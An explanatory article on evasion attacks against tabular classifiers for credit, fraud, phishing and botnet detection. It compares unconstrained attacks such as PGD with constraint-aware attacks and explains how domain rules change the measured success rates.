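# How unconstrained attacks misstate the vulnerability of tabular classifiers

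## What counts as a successful attack on a tabular classifier?

A tabular classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts rows of named features into classes. For example, a model might use a loan's amount, interest rate and term, along with the borrower's income, to predict whether the borrower will repay. Other tabular classifiers label card payments as fraudulent or genuine, web addresses as phishing or legitimate, and network traffic as botnet or ordinary. Some, such as random forests and the widely used XGBoost models, consist of decision trees, and others are neural networks.

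An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model gives the wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers first studied these attacks in image recognition and later ran the same algorithms on tables. But rows in a table follow rules that pixels do not, and an attack that ignores those rules can produce a loan or a web address that could not exist. Some studies count such rows as successes. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of tabular attacks and traced the first warning about applying image attacks to tables to *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019).

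### One step of projected gradient descent

Many of these studies use projected gradient descent (PGD) or a variant of it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the paper usually cited for PGD, poses the attacker's problem as a maximisation: among all the changes in an allowed set, find the one that makes the model's loss largest. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. PGD approaches the maximum in small steps:

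$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x\, l(h(x^{t}), y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the record after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $h$ the model and $l$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x l$ measures how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. The function sgn keeps only the direction, up or down, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. If the record is now further from the original than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back within that distance. Researchers measure the distance with a norm: $L_2$ is straight-line distance, $L_\infty$ is the largest change in any single feature, and $L_0$ is the number of features changed. Decision trees have no usable gradient, so attacks on them use other kinds of search.

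Suppose a borrower takes out a loan of 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1 per cent a month, with a monthly instalment of 332.14 dollars, and a neural network correctly predicts that the borrower will default. The network's inputs are scaled, so the amount becomes 0.25 (out of 40,000) and the instalment becomes 0.332 (out of 1,000). If the gradient is +0.4 for the amount, −1.5 for the instalment and zero for everything else, PGD uses only the signs, so a step of size 0.02 raises the amount to 0.27 and lowers the instalment to 0.312. Both changes are within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05, so the projection leaves them as they are. Two more steps in the same directions would bring each change to 0.06, which the projection would cut back to 0.05.

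After one step, the record describes a loan of $10,800 with a monthly instalment of $312.14. The correct instalment for that amount on those terms is $358.71. If the network now predicts repayment, PGD has met its objective with a loan that no lender could have issued.

### Small changes in pictures and in rows

In image recognition, the budget is a proxy for what people can see. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) states the assumption that if a change is small enough, people see the same picture and would give it the same label, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. The only constraint on a pixel is that its value must stay between a fixed minimum and maximum, which clipping enforces. The measure is rough even for images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* points out that a rotated copy of an image can be far from the original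 under these norms.

A small change to a row in a table can greatly change its meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from employed to unemployed. This alters only one feature, the smallest change possible under $L_0$, but a lender who then rejects the applicant is probably right to do so, and the model has not been fooled. A small change can also produce a row that makes no sense, like the 10,800-dollar loan with the instalment of a smaller one. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) attributes this to the norms, which limit movement in a continuous space without accounting for correlations between features or the borders between categories. It gives the example of the fast gradient sign method, a one-step forerunner of PGD, whose altered records are visibly separate from the original data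 in the Adult census dataset.

The distance also depends on how the features are scaled. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) scales every feature to lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible $L_2$ distance is the square root of the number of features, which is 6.86 for its credit data and about 27.5 for its botnet data. It allows the attacker a distance of 0.2 on the credit data and 4 on the botnet data, roughly 3 and 15 per cent of the maximum. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for financial models, instead uses an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 on standardised features. Success rates from such different budgets are hard to compare.

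### The rules that real records satisfy

A domain constraint is a rule that every real record in a domain satisfies. The 2021 framework provides a small formal language for writing such rules, built from arithmetic, comparisons and the connectives "and" and "or". *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier preprint of the 2024 attack paper, sorts the constraints into four kinds.

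Immutability means that an attacker cannot change certain features. In the Lending Club credit data, these are the 19 features the lender controls. Boundaries set a minimum and a maximum for each feature; an age, for instance, lies between 0 and 120. For the credit data, the researchers used the lowest and highest values in the training set as boundaries, which is convenient but would exclude a genuine applicant with an income above the highest in that set.

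A feature's type can be continuous, whole-number or categorical. Models usually read a category through one-hot encoding, a block of columns with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the rest. PGD changes all of these columns by fractional amounts, so it can produce a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, an example given by Zeng and colleagues. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) treat a block as invalid if it has a value other than 0 or 1, several active columns, or no active column. They acknowledge that an empty block can be genuine when the encoder has left out one category's column, but they still count it as invalid.

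Relations tie two or more features together. The loan instalment $I$ follows from the amount $L$, the monthly rate $r$ and the term in months $T$:

$$I = L \cdot \frac{r(1+r)^{T}}{(1+r)^{T}-1}$$

Other relations are simpler, such as the rule that a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber the borrower's accounts in total.

Immutability differs from the other constraints because it limits what the attacker can change, not which records can exist. A loan record with a different credit score is possible, but the applicant has no way to write it. Zeng and colleagues therefore separate feasibility, whether the record could exist, from capability, whether the attacker could produce it.

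Without constraints, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_c h_c(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p \leq \epsilon,$$

where $h_c$ is the model's score for class $c$. In words, the class with the highest score is wrong and the change stays within the budget. With constraints, the same change must also satisfy

$$x+\delta \models \Omega,$$

which means that the altered record obeys every rule in the set $\Omega$. An altered record that does so is a valid example; many papers say "feasible".

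Validity in this sense depends on which rules were written down. If the rules are correct, every real loan or website yields a row that satisfies $\Omega$, but some impossible rows may satisfy it too. A shorter list of rules lets more of them through. The rules can also be enforced in deployment. The 2023 preprint describes a monitoring system that quarantines any input that breaks a rule and returns a rejection, so a fraudster who submits an impossible application is turned down.

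### The datasets

Few public tables have known rules, and studies keep reusing the same ones. The figures below for the first three come from *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of more than 200 neural-network models, and those for the fraud sets come from FraudBench. The fourth column gives the share of records in the class an attacker would want to escape.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Share | Rules between or within features |
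|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 1,220,092 | 47 after encoding | 20% | 10 relations |
| CTU-13 | 198,128 | 756 | 0.7% | 360 relations |
| URL | 11,430 | 63 | 50% | 14 relations |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 392 raw | 3.5% | valid categories, no negative amounts |
| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 11 raw | 0.6% | valid categories, ranges |
| CCFD | 284,807 | 30 | 0.17% | none with a known meaning |

LCLD derives from the public loan data of Lending Club, an American lending platform. Every record is a loan that Lending Club accepted, and the label records whether the borrower repaid it or the lender wrote it off, though papers often describe the two classes as accepted and rejected applications. The dataset's makers dropped the features that a lender would not know at the time of the request. The instalment formula is one of the dataset's ten relations.

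CTU-13 contains ordinary and botnet traffic from the network of CTU University. Chernikova and Oprea summarised this traffic by port as packet counts, byte counts and durations. An attacker can change 432 of the 756 features. One rule caps packets at 1,500 bytes, and another lets an attacker add connections but not remove them.

The URL dataset has equal numbers of phishing and legitimate addresses. Half of its 14 relations are linear (for example, a hostname is never longer than the whole address) and half are conditional (for example, an address that contains "http" also contains a slash). Some features, such as page rank, come from outside services rather than the address itself.

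IEEE-CIS contains online card transactions, and Sparkov contains simulated card payments. CCFD contains card payments whose features were anonymised with principal component analysis. The resulting columns have no readable meaning, so Zeng and colleagues use CCFD as a control in which rules can make no difference.

Papers sometimes use the same name for different versions of a dataset. The main table of *Tabular Bench* lists LCLD with 28 features and 9 constraints, while its appendix gives 47 and 10, as the 2021 framework does; the smaller feature count may treat each one-hot block as a single feature. Zeng and colleagues built their own LCLD with 1,340,968 records and 63 raw features, which become 188 after encoding, and used a tenth of the records. The 2021 paper splits the CTU-13 relations into 326 linear and 34 non-linear ones, whereas the 2024 papers call all 360 linear. These differences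 do not overturn any result, but they are a reason to give little weight to small gaps between two papers' success rates on "LCLD".

### Three ways to keep score

Experiments on these datasets usually start with records from the class an attacker wants to leave, such as phishing addresses, botnet flows, or loans heading for default. The raw success rate is the share of attacked records whose prediction flips, whether or not the altered record is valid. The valid success rate is the share for which the attack finds an example that is both misclassified and valid. An attack could find a valid example and a misclassified example for every loan and still have a valid success rate of zero, if no single example was both.

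Robust accuracy is the share of records that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that it equals one minus the success rate only if the model classified every attacked record correctly beforehand. Suppose a model recognises 90 of 100 phishing addresses. An attack on those 90 flips 60 predictions, and 15 of the 60 altered addresses are valid. The raw success rate is 67 per cent and the valid success rate is 17 per cent. Robust accuracy over all 100 addresses is 30 per cent if every flip counts and 75 per cent if only valid ones do.

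Both of the 2024 papers follow the stricter convention and score an invalid example as a failed attack. Their figures also have to be compared with the model's accuracy before the attack. One of their LCLD models, a network called TabTransformer, starts with an accuracy of 69.5 per cent, so a robust accuracy of 69.5 per cent means the attack did not lower its accuracy.

Other papers measure success differently. Silva and colleagues' misclassification rate compares predictions before and after the attack and ignores the true label, so it also counts flips from wrong to right. Zeng and colleagues report the number of valid flips and their share of all flips, which would be 15 out of 60 in the example. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses only the compliant examples as the denominator for robust accuracy. Plain accuracy is a poor guide where fraud is rare. On CCFD, a model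 that classifies every payment as genuine is right 99.83 per cent of the time. *FraudBench* therefore relies on the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks fraud above genuine payments.

### The claim and its two parts

Researchers still use unconstrained attacks, which limit only the size of the change. Silva and colleagues cite studies that generate invalid examples and still score them. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests attacks on network-intrusion data. It lets the attacker change every feature and leaves the enforcement of types, ranges and relations to future work.

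Critics commonly object that such attacks overstate how vulnerable tabular classifiers are, because most of the altered records are invalid. Checking the records against a list of rules can confirm that they are invalid, but that isn't enough to show that the model is safer than reported. In the phishing example, 45 of the 60 flips were invalid, but each of those 45 addresses might also have had a valid disguise that PGD never looked for.

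If an attack never missed an adversarial example, its raw success rate would be an upper bound on the success rate with valid changes only, because valid changes are a subset of all changes within the budget. Real attacks miss many examples. An attack designed to search among valid records may find some that PGD missed, in which case the success rate that remains after discarding PGD's invalid examples is too low.

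Researchers who work on constrained attacks do not all describe the error in the same direction. The 2021 framework paper warns only that attacks that ignore domain constraints would distort the assessment of robustness. Zeng and colleagues argue that a low count of valid flips may result from an inefficient attack and be little evidence about the model. *Tabular Bench* reports that ignoring domain constraints overestimates robustness, whereas the usual complaint is that it underestimates it.

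## Why do unconstrained attacks break domain rules, and how often?

An attack can make a loan record false by changing a single feature. If it raises the amount of the 10,000-dollar loan by 5 per cent and leaves the instalment at 332.14 dollars, the instalment is 16.61 dollars a month below the 348.75 dollars given by the formula. PGD does not detect the error, because neither the loss nor the perturbation budget depends on the formula.

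Unconstrained attacks also break rules about categories and lengths. If three columns record a connection's protocol (TCP, UDP and ICMP) as 1, 0 and 0, a PGD step of 0.02 can change them to 0.98, 0.02 and 0.02, which represents no valid protocol. A phishing address made up of "https://" and an 18-character hostname is 26 characters long. If an attack subtracts five from the recorded address length and adds five to the hostname length, the record describes a 23-character hostname inside a 21-character address.

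Simonetto's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, traces domain rules to two sources. Some rules come from the real world, such as the requirement that a valid bank transaction have a positive amount. Others arise when engineers calculate new features from old ones. If a record contains both the smallest and the average transaction in a customer's history, the smallest cannot exceed the average. Each such total, ratio or average depends on the data used to calculate it, but PGD changes it as though it were independent.

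### Rules with and without slack

At this loan's rate and term, the instalment is always 3.32 per cent of the amount. On the network's scales (40,000 dollars for the amount and 1,000 for the instalment), the rule becomes

$$i = 1.329\,\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the scaled amount and $i$ the scaled instalment. A change that keeps the loan valid must therefore move the instalment 1.329 times as far as the amount, in the same direction. But the sign function in PGD moves both features by the same distance in each step. Even if the gradient points upwards for both, a step of 0.02 adds 800 dollars to the amount and 20 dollars to the instalment, when the formula requires 26.57 dollars. The valid pairs of amount and instalment lie on a straight line, and almost every step from a point on a line leads off it. A smaller budget makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it.

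A program that checks records has to allow for rounding. The documentation of TabularBench, the software that accompanies the benchmark, describes an equality test with an adjustable tolerance, which widens the line into a narrow band. Suppose the tolerance is one dollar, and an attack moves the instalment to a random value within 50 dollars of the original, regardless of how it changes the amount. The band covers at most 2 dollars of that 100-dollar range, so the loan passes at most 2 per cent of the time. With three such equalities on separate features, the chance of passing all three is at most 8 in a million.

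Rules that allow only a few values are like equalities in that almost any small change breaks them. In LCLD, a loan's term is either 36 or 60 months. If these values are scaled to 0 and 1, a step of 0.02 turns 36 months into 36.48.

An inequality leaves more room. Any linear one can take the form $a \cdot x \leq b$, where $a$ lists the weight of each feature in the rule. The slack, $b - a \cdot x$, measures how far the record is from breaking it. If no feature can move by more than $\epsilon$, the most slack that a change $\delta$ can use up is

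$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} a\cdot\delta = \epsilon \sum_i |a_i|.$$

A record with at least this much slack still satisfies the rule after any change within the budget. In the rule that a hostname is never longer than its address, the weights are 1 and −1, so their absolute values sum to 2. If each length can change by up to five characters, the rule will still hold for any address with at least ten characters outside the hostname. The short phishing address above has only the eight characters of "https://" outside its hostname, while an address with a long path might have seventy. Rules that require an equality have no slack for any record.

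The number of rules matters too, because a record is valid only if it satisfies all of them. If an attack satisfied each rule 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 75 per cent of its altered records would satisfy all 14 relations of the URL dataset, but only 0.07 per cent would satisfy all 360 relations of CTU-13. Real rules are not independent, because they share features, but a long list is still much harder to satisfy by accident.

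An attack can break fewer rules by changing fewer features, since a change can break a rule only if it touches one of the features in that rule. PGD changes every feature with a non-zero gradient. If an attack instead changed 3 of the URL dataset's 63 features at random, it would leave any given two-feature rule untouched 91 per cent of the time. But changing fewer features does not help when one of them is part of an equality. For example, raising the loan amount alone is the smallest possible change under $L_0$, and it always produces a false record.

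### PGD and a tree attack on four datasets

In their 2021 framework paper, Simonetto and colleagues measured how often unconstrained attacks produce valid examples. They trained neural networks on LCLD and CTU-13, and random forests on those two datasets, the URL data and a collection of Windows programs. The collection contains 17,584 programs, half of them malware, and has 24,222 features. They attacked 4,000 randomly chosen loans that ended in default, 389 botnet records, 1,308 malware programs and 1,129 phishing URLs.

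PGD cannot run on forests, so they used an attack that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had designed for single decision trees. Each node of a tree compares a feature with a threshold, and the attack changes features to flip these comparisons until the tree's prediction changes. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues had adapted the attack to forests by applying it to one tree after another until the forest's overall prediction changed.

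| Model | Dataset | Attack | Prediction flips | Obeys the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LCLD | PGD | 22.20% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural network | CTU-13 | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | LCLD | Tree attack | 11.86% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | CTU-13 | Tree attack | 13.02% | 79.36% | 0% |
| Random forest | Malware | Tree attack | 51.99% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | URL | Tree attack | 11.25% | 84.23% | 8.50% |

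The "flips" column is the raw success rate, and the last column is the valid success rate. PGD fooled the botnet network on every record, but none of the altered records was valid. Changes to immutable features cannot explain this, because the researchers calculated the gradient only over the mutable ones. PGD still produced no valid adversarial examples when they varied the $L_2$ budget from 0.025 to 0.4 on LCLD, or when they ran up to 2,000 iterations on both datasets. This fits the argument about equalities, because a larger budget does not make equalities easier to satisfy.

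Some of the zeros for the tree attack are harder to interpret because the paper counts a record as obeying the rules only if it also lies within the perturbation budget. For malware, the budget was an $L_2$ distance of 0.2, but switching on a single yes-or-no feature moves a record by a distance of 1. Some altered programs may have failed because they were too far from the original, whether or not they broke a rule.

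The URL forest is the exception. The percentages correspond to 127 flipped addresses, of which 96 were valid, so enforcing the rules removed only about a quarter of the successes. The dataset has few relations, and those that the paper describes are inequalities and if-then conditions, which often still hold after a feature changes. For example, an address with "http" must have a slash, and an attack can lower the slash count without breaking that rule as long as one slash remains. The tree attack also changes only features tested at the nodes it visits. More lenient rules also contributed. The paper reports immutable features for the other three datasets but none for URL, so an altered record can count as valid even if the attack raised the site's page rank, which a phisher cannot simply rewrite.

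On CTU-13, the tree attack satisfied the domain rules for 79.36 per cent of the records, and PGD for none. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but much of it is probably due to the number of features each attack changes. PGD can change all 432 mutable features at once and so disturb most of the 360 relations, while the tree attack can leave most features unchanged.

Its high rate of valid records was of no use to an attacker, however. The attack flipped the prediction for about 50 botnet records, and none of them were valid. About 40 would have been if validity had nothing to do with fooling the forest. The forest still classified all the valid altered records as botnet traffic, and the attack may barely have changed some of them. About 21 per cent of all altered records on this dataset were invalid, but only the invalid share of the successful ones affects the success rate, and that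 share was 100 per cent.

### Why a solver could not repair the examples

Simonetto and colleagues tried to repair PGD's adversarial examples with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. For each example, the solver searched for a nearby record that satisfied all the rules and stayed within the budget. On CTU-13 it always found one, but the network correctly classified every repaired record as botnet traffic. On LCLD it found a valid record for only 2.43 per cent of the loans, and the network classified all of those correctly too.

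A repair can undo an attack, as it does for the loan that PGD changed to 10,800 dollars with an instalment of 312.14 dollars. If a solver keeps the rate and term fixed and finds the nearest valid loan, measured on the network's scales, the result is about 9,905 dollars with an instalment of about 329 dollars, which is almost the original loan. With the gradients in that example (+0.4 for the amount and −1.5 for the instalment), PGD's step raised the loss by about 0.038, and only about 0.004 of that increase remains after the repair. Nearly all of the increase came from the mismatch between the two features, which the repair removes.

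The solver also searches for a valid record close to PGD's example, regardless of the model's prediction. It could therefore miss a valid adversarial example that is a little further away in another direction. This means the 100 per cent repair rate on CTU-13 doesn't show that the botnet detector is safe from valid attacks.

The low repair rate on LCLD needs a different explanation. The solver probably had trouble with the search, since seven of the ten LCLD relations are non-linear. The paper says that the solver sometimes found no solution within the budget, but if the researchers measured the budget from the original loan, a solution always existed, because the original is itself a valid record at distance zero. Ghamizi and colleagues also had trouble with a solver. On HELOC, a credit dataset whose rules involve at most two features each, they ran an attack that translates a whole forest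 into logical formulas. After 20 hours, it had not produced a single adversarial example that satisfied the rules.

### A bank's overdraft system

Ghamizi and colleagues also attacked a system built by BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. When a payment would take a customer's balance below zero, a random forest of 500 trees decides whether to approve the overdraft or send the request to an employee. By the time of the study, the system had processed more than 400,000 requests. Each request has 46 features, of which a customer can change 16.

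The researchers started from every test request the forest had classified correctly. They ran the tree attack on the forest itself, and ran two other attacks on a neural network they had trained to imitate the forest. These were PGD and an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The raw success rate was 74.86 per cent for the tree attack, 17.30 per cent for PGD and 80.00 per cent for the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the valid success rate was zero for all three.

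The size of the changes made no difference to this result. The average $L_2$ distance was 10.64 for the tree attack, 0.37 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.10 for PGD. The bank did not allow the researchers to publish its features and rules, so readers cannot check which rules the altered requests broke. The paper gives examples of comparable rules, such as that a debt ratio must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income, and that a risk level must be a whole number from 1 to 10. Even a small continuous change to either value breaks its rule.

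The researchers then built some of the rules into the tree attack. The new version left immutable features alone, checked the limits on each feature, and updated the features that depended on the ones it had changed. From 4,000 correctly rejected requests, it produced valid records for 0.20 per cent and flipped the prediction for 25.85 per cent, but never did both for the same request. A search whose only objective was to satisfy the rules found no valid records. It started from random values for the mutable features, and nothing in its objective kept it near the original request, which was valid.

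The forest was still vulnerable. Ghamizi and colleagues built a genetic search that optimised for misclassification, validity, a small change and a large overdraft together, and it found valid adversarial examples for 17.2 per cent of the same 4,000 requests.

### Network traffic

The zeros on credit data are not typical of every dataset. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, a widely used network-intrusion dataset, and altered only the malicious traffic. They report that up to 80.3 per cent of the adversarial examples were invalid. PGD and the related fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods produced many invalid examples because they tend to modify every feature. The Carlini-Wagner attack had the lowest invalid share. Grini and colleagues considered the Jacobian-based saliency map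 attack the most practical for a real attacker because it changes only a few features.

Their filter is less strict than the rules for LCLD. It first rounds yes-or-no features to 0 or 1, which would repair the fractional protocol in the example above. It then rejects any record whose protocol, service and connection flag are incompatible. For instance, SSH runs over TCP, so it cannot appear with UDP. But the published filter doesn't compare durations, packet counts and byte counts with one another, so a record with an impossible combination of these can pass. Adding such checks could only raise the invalid share or leave it unchanged.

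The paper's headline figure could also change considerably depending on how one line of the filter's code rounds values. The paper's text describes rounding to the nearest whole number, but the printed algorithm casts values to integers, which in Python turns 0.98 into 0. If a record's protocol indicator is 0.98, casting it to 0 removes the protocol and the record fails the check. Rounding it to 1 would keep the protocol.

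Grini and colleagues then tested the same examples on seven other models, before and after filtering. Their severity measure fell from 53.80 to 1.70 per cent for PGD on a support vector machine, but only from 39.20 to 31.39 per cent for the Carlini-Wagner attack on a random forest. For the saliency map attack on a nearest-neighbour model, it rose from 35.39 to 44.13 per cent. Discarding records cannot increase the number of successes, so the figures after filtering must either use the surviving records as their denominator or include the effects of rounding. They are therefore not valid success rates in the sense used here, and the large drops do not show what share of the original attacks survived.

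Silva and colleagues tested two attacks with and without constraints, running each on 1,000 records from GeNIS, another network-intrusion dataset. The attacks, BoundaryAttack and HopSkipJump, need only the model's predicted labels and use repeated queries to search near the border between classes. The target was CatBoost, a model made of decision trees, which used just four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection.

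Without constraints, BoundaryAttack changed 68.8 per cent of the predictions and HopSkipJump 81.8 per cent, but the altered records were unrealistic. Columns that should have contained 0 or 1 for the state of the connection held values as high as 247,739, probably because the attack applied the range of the byte counts to every column. In the constrained versions, after the attack finished, the tool rounded the byte count to a whole number and, in each category, set the column with the highest value to 1 and the others to 0. The misclassification rate fell to 9.4 per cent for BoundaryAttack and 42.9 per cent for HopSkipJump.

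Unlike the solver's repairs, these left many attacks successful. Rounding a category can complete a switch that the attack had begun, such as from one connection state to another, whereas the nearest valid loan lay close to where the attack started. The distances support this explanation. Each switched category adds 2 to the tool's distance measure, and the median distance was 2.0 for the constrained BoundaryAttack and 4.0 for the constrained HopSkipJump, equivalent to one and two switches. When both the protocol and the connection state change, the new state may not exist in the new protocol. The study leaves such dependencies between features to future work, so 42.9 per cent may still be too high.

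Silva and colleagues' tool also combines several attacks into a robustness score from 0 to 100, in which invalid and distant examples count for little. The model scored 83 under the unconstrained attacks, which the tool labels "very robust". It scored 65 under the constrained versions together with an attack designed for tabular data that changed 89.2 per cent of the predictions. When only the most effective attacks were counted, the scores were 73 and 13. The researchers warn that a user who tests a model with unsuitable attacks may wrongly judge it robust.

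### Rates that belong to one attack and one dataset

How often an attack breaks domain rules depends on the combination of attack and dataset, and on which rules the researchers chose to check. Of the seven attacks on NSL-KDD, the Carlini-Wagner attack had the smallest share of invalid examples, but all of its examples for the Luxembourg bank were invalid. The tree attack produced valid examples for most URL and CTU-13 records but for none of the LCLD loans. PGD broke the rules every time on CTU-13.

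The model can also matter. When Grini and colleagues replaced their network with a convolutional one, PGD and three other attacks produced no valid examples on the same data. They suggest that more complex models have decision boundaries that are harder to cross with valid changes. But they tested only unconstrained attacks, which may have missed valid examples that exist. Readers can't correct another paper's success rate by subtracting the 80.3 per cent from this study. They would need to check that paper's own adversarial examples against the rules of its dataset.

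## Do the models stay vulnerable when the attacker obeys the rules?

Most of the models that researchers have tested remain vulnerable when the attacker obeys the rules. A constraint-aware attack enforces the domain constraints while it searches for a record that is both misclassified and valid. On the credit and phishing data, such attacks often succeed on more records than an unconstrained attack. On botnet traffic, the results differ widely between models, and some results depend on how long the attack runs.

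The 10,000-dollar loan shows how a valid attack can exist where PGD finds none. If PGD uses its whole $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05, it produces a loan of 12,000 dollars with a monthly instalment of 282.14 dollars. With the same gradients as before (+0.4 for the amount and −1.5 for the instalment), this raises the loss by about 0.095, but moving to the nearest valid loan would undo nearly all of it, as with the smaller step.

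But a loan of 8,495 dollars with an instalment of 282.14 dollars is also valid and within the budget, and it raises the loss by about 0.060. PGD moves away from this loan because it treats each feature separately, and the gradient for the amount points upwards. When the instalment has to follow the amount, borrowing less works better for the attacker than borrowing more, because the lower instalment raises the loss by more than the lower amount reduces it.

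### Penalties for broken rules

In their 2021 framework paper, Simonetto and colleagues adapted PGD to look for such loans. Their attack, constrained projected gradient descent (C-PGD), translates each rule into a penalty, which is zero when a record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves away from obeying it. If a borrower has more open accounts than accounts in total, the penalty is the size of the excess. For the rule that a term is 36 or 60 months, it is the distance to the nearer of the two. For the instalment formula, it is the gap between the recorded instalment and the correct one. C-PGD then subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD maximises:

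$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \leq \epsilon}\; l(h(x+\delta), y) - \sum_{\omega_i \in \Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x+\delta, \omega_i)$$

Here each $\omega_i$ is one rule in the set $\Omega$. In the loan example, PGD's first step leaves the instalment 46.57 dollars too low, which gives a penalty of 0.047 on the network's scale. Lowering the loan amount by one unit now reduces the penalty by 1.329 and the loss by only 0.4, so the next step turns to lowering the amount. It also lowers the instalment further, because the instalment affects the loss (1.5) more than the penalty (1).

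This works best for convex penalties, whose graphs are bowl-shaped, so going downhill leads to the minimum. C-PGD leaves the other penalties out of the gradient and uses a repair function after each step to adjust the features in the corresponding rules.

C-PGD had modest success. On the LCLD network, it found a valid record for 61.68 per cent of the loans and flipped the prediction for 22.03 per cent, but did both with the same record for only 9.85 per cent. Doubling the number of iterations to 2,000 raised this to 10.75 per cent. On CTU-13, C-PGD produced no valid records. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the 360 relations. Each adds a penalty with its own gradient, and some of these gradients point in opposite directions.

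### Evolutionary search

The same paper introduces a second attack, MoEvA2, which doesn't use gradients. It starts with a population of copies of the original record. The researchers found that this worked better than starting from random values, because the original already obeys every rule. In each generation, the attack combines pairs of records, changes some of their mutable features at random, and scores the results on three objectives: the model's probability for the original class, the distance from the original, and the total penalty for broken rules. It gives priority to records that no other record beats on all three.

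MoEvA2 needs only the model's predicted probabilities, so it also works on random forests, but it assumes that the attacker knows the rules. The table compares its results with the raw success rates of the unconstrained attacks (PGD for the networks and the tree attack for the forests).

| Model | Dataset | Unconstrained attack, raw | MoEvA2, raw | MoEvA2, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LCLD | 22.20% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
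| Neural network | CTU-13 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | LCLD | 11.86% | 61.84% | 41.51% |
| Random forest | CTU-13 | 13.02% | 7.62% | 5.41% |
| Random forest | Malware | 51.99% | 100% | 39.30% |
| Random forest | URL | 11.25% | 32.06% | 31.89% |

The raw success rate of an unconstrained attack can overestimate or underestimate how often a rule-abiding attacker could succeed. Judged by MoEvA2's valid success rate, it was too high by 8 percentage points for the CTU-13 forest and 13 for the malware forest. It was too low by 21 points for the URL forest, 30 for the LCLD forest and 75 for the LCLD network. For the CTU-13 network the two rates were equal, even though none of PGD's examples were valid.

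### Attack strength and constraints

MoEvA2 differs from PGD both in obeying the rules and in how it searches. Rules can only take options away from an attacker, so they cannot explain the rise from 22.20 to 97.48 per cent. MoEvA2 must search better on LCLD. All its valid examples lie within the $L_2$ distance of 0.2 that PGD was also allowed, so PGD could in principle have found any of them, but it missed an adversarial example for at least 75 per cent of the loans.

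The paper and its appendices don't explain why PGD did so badly on LCLD. The budget there is much smaller than the 4 used on CTU-13, but it was large enough for MoEvA2, so the search settings are a more likely cause. The same group later suspected that C-PGD's fixed schedule of step sizes and single starting point were weaknesses, and plain PGD may have had similar problems.

Comparing MoEvA2's raw and valid rates shows the effect of the rules more clearly, because the algorithm is the same in both columns. The valid rate is lower by 2.4 points for the LCLD network, 20 for the LCLD forest, 61 for the malware forest and almost nothing for URL. But, as with the tree attack, some of the altered records may have failed only because they were too far from the original, which could account for much of the malware gap.

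The underestimates in the table are also more certain than the overestimates, because a valid adversarial example proves that the model is vulnerable on that record, while a failed search may have stopped too early. On the CTU-13 network, MoEvA2 succeeded on 12.92 per cent of the records after 100 generations, 99.48 per cent after 500 and 100 per cent after 1,000. If the researchers had stopped at 100, PGD's 100 per cent would have looked like a large overestimate. They continued because the model's botnet probability was still slowly falling. The malware search ran for only 100 generations, so its 39.30 per cent may be too low. The search on the CTU-13 forest ran for 1,000, so its 5.41 per cent is better evidence of an overestimate.

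### A stronger gradient attack

MoEvA2 is slow, so in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* Simonetto and colleagues returned to gradient-based attacks for a faster alternative. Their attack, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), keeps the penalties from C-PGD but changes how the search moves.

The attack starts with a step twice as large as the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps improved the objective, or if the best result so far has stopped improving. It adds momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of the last one. It runs from two starting points, the original record and a random point within the budget, in case the search gets stuck among invalid records near one of them.

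After every step, CAPGD recalculates the features that the rules set equal to a formula, such as a loan's instalment, which depends on the amount, rate and term. Unlike the solver that failed to rescue PGD's examples, this repair lets the attack continue from the corrected record and make up for what the repair undid. Without the repair, the robust accuracy of one LCLD network, TabNet, rose from 6.3 to 30.4 per cent. Removing it made no real difference on URL, as expected, because the rules there are mostly inequalities and conditions.

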